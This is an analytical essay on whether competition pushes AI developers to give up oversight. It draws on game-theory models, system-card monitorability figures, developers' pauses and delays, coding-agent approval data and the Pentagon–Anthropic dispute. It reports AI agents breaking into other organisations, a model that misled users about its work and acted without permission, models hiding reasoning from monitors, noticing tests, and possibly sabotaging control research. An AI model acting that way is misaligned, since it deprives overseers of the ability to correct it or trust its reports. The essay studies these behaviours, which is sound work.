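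It also matters which companies a safety floor covers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both companies can improve the system's safety, and they share the revenue. In their model, a weak floor on the specialist alone could make the final product less safe than no floor at all.

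Suppose that without regulation the developer contributes 6 units of safety and the specialist 4, for a total of 10 (the numbers are invented). The government then bars the specialist from selling any product with a total below 8. The product already passes, but the developer can now cut its contribution to 3, knowing that the specialist has to add 5 to reach the floor. The total then falls to 8. Before the rule, the developer couldn't count on the specialist to make up the difference.

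Higher minimum standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. This favours rules like Amodei's, which apply to the companies that train the models, over rules that apply only to the businesses that use them.

### When information is enough

Whether developers need penalties depends on which game they are in. In the two-developer game, a prisoner's dilemma, a developer's payoff is 4 higher with low oversight whatever its rival does, so even perfect information about the rival would not change its best choice.

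The earlier race for AGI was a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, because each firm would race only if its rival did. With the numbers in that example, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. Evaluators that both firms trusted could prevent that race just by reporting that neither had started.

Reassurance would also stop the rush to release that Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out, but it would not stop a rush in which each firm gains by releasing early no matter what its rival does.

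Repeated competition can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like an assurance game. Suppose the two developers agree on high oversight, and each will switch to low oversight for good if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 4 in every round until its rival notices, then loses 6 in every later round. If developers value each round 10% less than the one before, a cheater comes out ahead only if its rival takes at least nine rounds to notice. Evaluators inside the companies could make the agreement hold by shortening that delay. Amodei makes a similar point in a passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, writing that voluntary standards will work better if permanent evaluators can verify them.

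Fudenberg and Koh prove a version of this for the two firms in their model. When the risk is low, no amount of openness makes restraint stable. When the risk is intermediate, restraint can last only if firms' hidden capabilities become known quickly enough. Faster progress in safety research also helps. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the paper's usual profit figures, firms might either race or hold back if safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. If it advances at 60% of that speed, it is no longer stable for firms to race forever.

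In the intermediate range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The model assumes that firms care only about profit, so the leader races to avoid losing about 1.5%. Leaders who cared even slightly about the danger might accept that loss, though their rival would still be racing.

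Nobody knows how well real competitors would respond to such arrangements. Fernández Domingos and Han found that players tended to answer one unsafe move with another, and they list commitments, monitoring and liability among the things future experiments should test. In Fudenberg and Koh's model with hidden capabilities, racing together remains a stable outcome however short the delay. Evaluators would therefore help two firms keep an agreement to slow down, but the firms would still have to reach one.

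## What developers did when oversight was costly

The leading AI developers had no binding agreement to slow down in 2026, so each decided alone how much to give up for oversight. Their choices only partly fit the prediction that competition would push them to the low-oversight end of the frontier and keep them there. In September, OpenAI released a model that was much harder to monitor than its predecessor, but less than four weeks later it cancelled the next one because it behaved worse. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. These sacrifices lasted only weeks or months, however, and most came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

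### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 3 September 2026. The card describes the model as released that day. But according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI announced on 7 September that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and all paying subscribers within days.

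OpenAI calls the fall in monitorability "substantial". Monitors usually did worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whether they read only the chain of thought or could also see the model's actions. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote at length, but Astra tended to write less than Sol and to leave out what the monitor needed. The table shows two other signs of monitorability alongside some of the alignment results.

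| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over its own reasoning, OpenAI's test | 16.1% | 60.9% | Worse |
| Control over its own reasoning, UK government test | 48% | 93% | Worse |
| Length of maths problem it can solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes | Worse for monitoring |
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% | Better |
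| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% | Better |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 | Better |

To test how well a model can control its written reasoning, researchers ask it to solve a problem while writing that reasoning in a particular way, such as all in lower case. They hope it will fail, because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily keep anything out of it. OpenAI's figures are for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words).

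The UK AI Security Institute also tested models on maths competition problems when they wrote no reasoning. It measured each problem's length by the time a person would need to solve it, and estimated the length at which each model failed half the time. Astra's limit was more than eight times Sol's, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI said it released Astra anyway because of the alignment results. The model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, and OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against harm. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that being able to check whether alignment training has worked is arguably even more important, for now, than the training methods themselves. By that standard, good alignment scores can't fully make up for lower monitorability, because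 researchers rely on monitoring to find out what the scores mean.

For the coding result, OpenAI's monitor looked for misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, so a model that wrote down less could be flagged less often without behaving any better. The office and warning tests seem less prone to this problem because they record what the model did.

But Astra also seems to notice tests more often. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw such awareness in about half of its samples when Astra reasoned for as long as it could. Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In the UK institute's simulated security exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet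 access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

### What OpenAI gained and gave up

OpenAI gained a much more capable product. The machine-learning author Raschka reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles, compared with 7.8% for Sol. Astra also needs fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy. Customers who pay by the token like short reasoning, but short reasoning accounts for most of the fall in monitorability. Competition therefore works directly against oversight here, even if nobody intends to make a model hard to read.

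OpenAI made up for some of the loss by extending its monitoring from its own staff to every customer who uses Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) puts the compute cost of monitoring OpenAI's own systems at 20%.

Monitoring more traffic can more than make up for a model being harder to monitor. In an invented example, a monitor catches 70% of harmful actions in the traffic it covers, but it covers only half of a company's traffic, so it catches 35% overall. If a new model lowers the 70% to 50% and the company starts monitoring everything, the monitor catches 50% overall. Once a company monitors all of its traffic, however, it can't offset further declines this way.

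OpenAI concedes that if its next models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card gives no figure for the limit. OpenAI also said it had no plans to offer a setting in which Astra answers without reasoning. Such a setting would presumably save customers time and money, but it would leave a monitor with only the model's actions to read.

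### Looping inside the network

Just before the launch, The Information reported that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also called looping. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once before writing the next token. A looped model repeats some of those layers before it writes, so more of its processing happens without producing text that people can read. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that anyone can download, which runs its 22 blocks of layers twice to get 44 steps of processing while storing only 22 blocks.

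Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka's account suggests a smaller gain. Running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once, so most of the saving is in memory. He cites experiments from September 2026 in which looped models needed roughly 7% to 18% less computing power to train to the same standard as ordinary models of the same size, with the same computation per token. That saving would help in a close race, but a developer could probably survive without it.

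Steven Adler said that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

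Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied the looping. He replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that monitorability is falling for reasons that don't depend on architecture. His essay gives three:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
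- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and controlling it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture changes didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still looking for the cause. Raschka also doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning, since more capable models in earlier families wrote less too. Outsiders can't check any of this without access to the model.

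If Pachocki is right, monitorability declined as capability increased, and OpenAI didn't deliberately trade it for speed when it designed Astra. OpenAI still had to decide whether to release Astra. This competitive pressure differs from a customer asking for fewer checks, because a company that scales up its models to keep pace with rivals may lose oversight at each step without ever deciding to.

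TNW points out that Pachocki was one of around forty people who wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., July 2025). The paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability and publish the results, including the tests' limitations. It also asked them to weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

OpenAI tested and published thoroughly. On launch day it released figures that made its best product look worse, though few customers probably wanted them. It is harder to tell how much those figures influenced the decision. Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried by the trend" because chain-of-thought monitoring has no good substitute.

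Pachocki said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". His fear makes sense if developers are in something like the stag hunt, where each holds back only while it believes the others will. A false report that OpenAI had given up readable reasoning could then lead a rival to give it up too. Micah Carroll, who works on OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, therefore called for shared bounds on monitorability.

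### Models and training runs held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* says CNBC confirmed the decision on 28 September. Customers never had the model, although some reports say OpenAI halted a rollout.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. But it more often misled users about what it had done, and it took actions and used outside tools without asking permission. OpenAI plans to train it further and use it as the basis for later models. The company shelved the model at a commercially awkward time. Anthropic released a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was due to open the next day.

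Within a month, OpenAI released a model that behaved better but was harder to monitor, and cancelled one that worked harder but behaved worse. An agent that lies about its work or acts without permission annoys customers, but few of them would notice if its reasoning revealed less to a monitor. Both decisions are what one would expect from a company that gives up capability only for the kinds of safety its customers can see. They also fit OpenAI's view that alignment protects people better than monitoring does.

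The cancellation was also a fairly small sacrifice. OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and said more were coming soon. The company had legal reasons for caution too. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

Anthropic appears to have given up more with Mythos. Tech Trenches reports that in April the company called the model too dangerous for the public, and that Amodei later said Anthropic had held it back from February to June. He thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He made this estimate months afterwards, while defending the company's record. But the top US developers are only a few months apart, so giving up a large part of such a lead is a substantial sacrifice.

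The companies also interrupted training and internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on a task for long periods. OpenAI paused its staff's access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, then restored limited access with new tests and monitoring. By the end of September, OpenAI had halted training of some of its most advanced models. Asianet Newsable attributes that halt to an agent that got past limits on internet access and contacted a public chatbot.

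Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training too, but that "neither" company "is stopping". They used part of the time to improve their alarms. Fortune (2026) described an OpenAI system meant to alert safety staff to suspicious activity within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if they couldn't resolve the alert in that time. By late September, the target for flagging suspicious activity was 15 minutes.

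### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. The decision was at least five weeks old, though many news outlets reported it as new. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay training a new model "for more than a month".

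Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that the setbacks have led to "costly delays".

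Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, and it would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which he expects to make up for some of the lost time. The company also kept releasing products to customers, with Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic used some of the six weeks for security work, which also helps it compete. It would lose much of its lead if a rival stole its model weights, so a purely commercial company might well delay a training run to prevent that. Dafoe would leave this kind of safety out of the argument. Anthropic also has more demand than its computing power can meet, so postponing a training run may free some machines for paying customers. The alignment work is better evidence that Anthropic's leaders gave something up for oversight, but the company hasn't said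 how much of the six weeks went to alignment and how much to security.

Outsiders can't easily verify the delay either. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. But the blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, as WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution, but there are several reasons not to:

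- Investors had known about a delay since October, before the shares began trading.
- The MSCI indexes were adding the company at the close that day, which forced funds that track them to buy its shares.
- The price was already volatile. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on 19 November, its first day of trading, and had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.
- The essay also called for laws that might burden Anthropic's competitors.

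The rise counts against one strong version of the competition argument, in which investors immediately punish any company that slows down. But investors might react very differently to a year-long delay, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

### AI research without human review

Developers' use of AI in their own research is where customers see least and the temptation to drop human review may be greatest. No developer publishes the share of its AI research that runs without human review. The figures they do publish measure other things:

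| Developer | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code added to its systems that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes that a person had to steer or contribute to | About 88% |

Fudan University dates the 80% figure to May 2026 and says the share was in single digits before early 2025. Tech Trenches reports the 26% figure, which comes from Anthropic's own index. The Google DeepMind figure appeared in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* in October.

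These figures don't show how much human review took place, because a person can steer a code change with a one-sentence description and never read the result, or read every line of a change that an AI system started alone. Google DeepMind's figure suggests that about 12% of its code changes needed no human steering or contribution, though people may still have checked them. Pistillo and colleagues found that people at Anthropic review only about one in 2,000 of the agent transcripts that automated monitors flag.

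METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks is improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

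If the central estimates are right, Anthropic without AI help would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier. A company that gave up that help while its rivals kept it would quickly fall behind. METR found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, so a company could require human review and still keep some of the gain. But the evidence is limited. METR found the staff interviews very hard to interpret, and when the report came out, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

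On 30 November Anthropic adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so his company's wait is about a fifth as long as the one he recommends for everyone. One would expect this gap from a company that would accept a long wait if its rivals had to wait too.

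The better a new model is at research, the more progress a company loses by waiting to use it. Suppose the new model would speed up research by 10% compared with the old one, which the company can still use. Waiting 14 days then loses 1.4 days of progress, and waiting 60 to 90 days loses 6 to 9. With a 50% speedup, the same waits lose 7 days and 30 to 45 days.

The longer wait would also have fitted badly with Anthropic's recent schedule. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 48 days after Opus 5.5. If a 60-day wait had begun when Opus 5.5 came out, Anthropic couldn't have used the model for capability research before Fable 5.2 was released. A 14-day wait would have taken up less than a third of the 48 days.

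Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, presumably so that it can benefit from the best model first. But this research is hard to separate from capability work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Anthropic itself decides what qualifies, and Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company checks the 14 days or publishes a log of what the new model worked on.

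The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the wait, which is to let people study a new model before it helps build the next one. During those two weeks, when people know the model least, it can already work on the methods they will use to control its successors. A misaligned model could do a lot of damage by sabotaging that work. The UK institute looked for this kind of sabotage in GPT-6 Astra and found none, but it ran the test in a simulation, and Astra is a different company's model.

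Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any developer to remove people entirely from recursive self-improvement. Pachocki, who takes a similar view of the risk, doesn't think greatly speeding up AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively, especially in the short term. Yet OpenAI is focusing its research on automating AI research because its leaders believe that is the only way to stay at the frontier.

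### Restraint before and after the break-ins

If developers held back only after something went wrong, their restraint is weaker evidence of what they would do in a year without incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the break-ins that became public from July onwards. This section therefore presents them alongside the companies' decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Break-in becomes public | Developer's decision |
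|---|---|---|
| February to June | | Anthropic holds back Mythos |
| April | | Anthropic starts moving about 150 product engineers to security |
| By 20 July | | OpenAI pauses staff access to its long-running model |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Claude broke into three organisations | |
| 5 August | Meta's Muse broke into another company | |
| By 1 September | | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training or releases |
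| 3 September | | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 18 September | Gemini had broken into three companies in May | |
| 28 September | | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By 26 October | | Anthropic delays pretraining |
| 30 November | | Anthropic announces its 14-day wait |

The break-ins can't explain the decisions about Mythos and the engineers, which came earlier. OpenAI made its decision about its long-running model before the attack on Hugging Face became public, though it was responding to failures it had seen itself. Everything from August onwards is harder to interpret.

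Amodei says the six-week delay had nothing to do with any incident. That may be true of the immediate decision, but Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei named the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in its own development, in his September essay, as the two things that changed his mind about slowing down. Similarly, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, but it had tightened its testing after the attack. For GPT-6 Astra, for instance, it built a test of whether the model would attack systems outside its assigned task, as the agents had done at Hugging Face.

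A developer can become more cautious after an incident because it expects a larger loss from the next failure, even if its values haven't changed. In the two-developer game at *k* = 2, low oversight stops being the more profitable choice once a developer raises its estimate of that loss from the original 400 to more than about 667. A summer of break-ins, lawsuits and hearings could easily raise a purely commercial company's estimate by that much, but its caution may then fade as memories of the incident do.

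Publicity also seems to have mattered, because companies that can keep failures quiet have less reason to change. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

### Applying the four tests

The competition argument has some predictive support. Someone who knew only that the leading developers were close together would probably have predicted that OpenAI would release Astra. But they would not have foreseen OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delay, since holding back puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when rivals are close. Knowing the leaders' stated values would have helped predict Anthropic's delay. It might not have helped with OpenAI, whose leaders expressed the same worries when they released Astra as when they cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

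Anthropic and Google offer the best comparison for the values test. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. That looks like a difference in priorities, though the companies also differ in size, finances and how far along their next models were. A change of leaders at either company would have been a cleaner test, but neither had one. Pachocki's account of OpenAI's research suggests that leaders' values have less influence, because the company is doing what he thinks the field as a whole should not do. Leaders' values seem to have had some effect on when companies train and release models, and much less on whether they automate their research.

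Developers easily survived sacrifices of this size. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months and later raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. OpenAI cancelled a model and kept selling its others. No developer has tried holding back for a year while its rivals carried on, let alone for the many years Lifland thinks safety requires.

The difference test is the hardest to apply. Anthropic led its rivals by only several months, so holding back Mythos can't have kept such abilities from the public for much longer than that. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, would-be customers could use Sonnet 5.5 the same day. The cancellation may still have prevented harm, because Astra was unusually prone to deceiving people and a substitute might not share that fault. Anthropic's delay won't affect the public until its next model would otherwise have come out, and by then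 Google or OpenAI may have released something better.

Astra's release may matter more than any of these acts of restraint. If Kokotajlo is right about precedent, other developers will now find it easier to release models that people can't monitor well. The monitorability results for their next models should show whether this happens, if they publish them as OpenAI did.

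## What customers choose

The argument that competition makes the choice between capability and oversight assumes that customers will leave over a small loss of capability or speed and care little about oversight. Coding agents are a good place to look for such customers because users decide for themselves how closely to supervise the agents, and the companies that sell them can record those decisions.

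### Approving less, interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

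These figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted coding agents more from the start, so the rise from 20% to 40% may partly reflect who becomes a heavy user.

Anthropic also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude judged whether a person was involved in each call, and found involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Sampling single calls also gives more weight to agents that take many steps.

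Anthropic thinks experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since approval is only one way to supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four ways: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing its work afterwards. A user could do all four without approving any individual action.

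The data support this only weakly. The figures for approvals and interruptions are separate averages, so they don't show that the people who switched off approvals are the ones who interrupt. Interruptions would probably rise anyway, because users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission and have to interrupt it instead. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

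When users interrupt an agent, they seem to be looking after their own work. In 32% of cases they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical details, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists concerns harm to other people.

### What approval was worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave more detail on how users respond when the agent asks them something.

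| What Claude Code users do | How often |
|---|---|
| Approve a request for permission | 97% of requests |
| Reject a plan that the agent proposes | 39% of plans |
| Start with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Have at some point switched the checks off, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether users are paying attention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. So Anthropic tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation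 to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows.

An automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the automatic check, which it calls auto mode, and its testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The company was more cautious in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reported that users accepted 93% of requests and that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The post says auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who approves every action carefully.

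Most users don't seem to be that careful. For them, approving every step was a dominated option, like option C in the coding-agent example, because it slowed the agent down and caught less than the automatic check did. The fact that they gave it up is therefore poor evidence that customers want less oversight. The quarter of sessions that began with the checks switched off are better evidence, because those users could have avoided most of the interruptions with auto mode and kept some protection.

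Those users were taking risks with their own work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing people's file systems. Agents have wiped entire drives and leaked login details to attackers. The paper attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which frequent requests wear users down until they approve everything automatically.

Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people pay more attention when a request gives them something substantial to judge. A very small survey in *Hedwig* (2026) also suggests this. Of 21 experienced users, 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. So customers may dislike interruptions more than oversight, and a developer whose agent asks fewer and better questions might not have to give up much capability or oversight.

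Users who leave approvals to an automatic check see less of what the agent is doing, even if the check stops more of the dangerous commands. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 respondents worried about losing their understanding of their code.

Developers also influence these choices through default settings. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had never picked a setting then got less manual approval and more automatic checking.

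### Price and capability

The automatic check uses extra tokens, and until August users paid for them. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code customers for them when it announced the new default, which suggests it thought even a small fee might put people off. But customers also had a commercial reason to want the check. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because constant requests for approval were pushing engineers to bypass permissions altogether. Among teams and businesses that adopted auto mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). Some of that difference may be because the most productive engineers adopted it first.

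Cheaper models could put more pressure on oversight. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so companies that host the same model have to compete on price. But consumers have mostly stayed with better-known products. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a market share of at most about 1% for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Businesses that pay for every token have more reason to switch to cheaper models.

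Switching to an open-weight model doesn't have to mean less oversight. A company that runs one itself can read all the reasoning the model writes, which OpenAI's customers can't do. It loses the developer's monitoring, but it can pay for a replacement out of what it saves. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on a closed model and could run an open-weight one for $40,000. If it switched and spent $10,000 on a monitor, it would still save $50,000. But it may prefer to keep the $10,000, especially if the monitor would mainly protect other people.

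Sales of GPT-6 Astra are a poor test of whether customers care about monitorability. A customer could have bought it for its capability or its better behaviour while regretting that it was harder to monitor. A better test would offer customers two versions of one model at the same price, one slightly more capable and the other easier to monitor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest case of a customer asking for fewer limits is the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

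In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the wording.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought current AI systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the company to remove the safeguards under the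 Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic, and that Anthropic was the only one of the four not supplying a new internal military network.

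OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions, and that it can enforce them better. Its models run only in the cloud, where it keeps control of its safeguards, and OpenAI staff with security clearance stay involved.

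But the contract's wording on weapons is weaker than that summary suggests. It forbids the department to let the system independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about preventing mass domestic surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March, OpenAI announced added wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans. This includes surveillance using personal data bought from companies, the gap Amodei had described.

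Some of OpenAI's other customers objected to the deal. The Decoder reports that users backed Anthropic and pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to number one in the App Store, and that OpenAI, under pressure, published details of its contract. These users rewarded a company for limits that mostly protect other people. Switching chat apps takes only minutes, and the ranking doesn't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT, but the reaction suggests that customers don't always push for fewer limits.

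### Who should control the system

The department also objected to the control Anthropic kept over Claude. A department memorandum, which Bot Mutiny quotes from the court's opinion, cited the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". The memorandum also described how an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which made officials doubt that the software would keep working when they needed it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

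A supplier's power to stop or correct a system is a form of oversight, but a customer can see it as a defect. The department wanted to decide for itself how to use Claude within the law. Other customers that depend on an AI system for critical work might also want their supplier to have less control, even if they supervise the system closely themselves.

The government carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She noted that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order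 lets the department choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a broader law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that a company manipulates a product when it trains a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the reasoning could also cover ordinary software companies that push out updates or cut off customers who don't pay.

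The dispute was still unresolved in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

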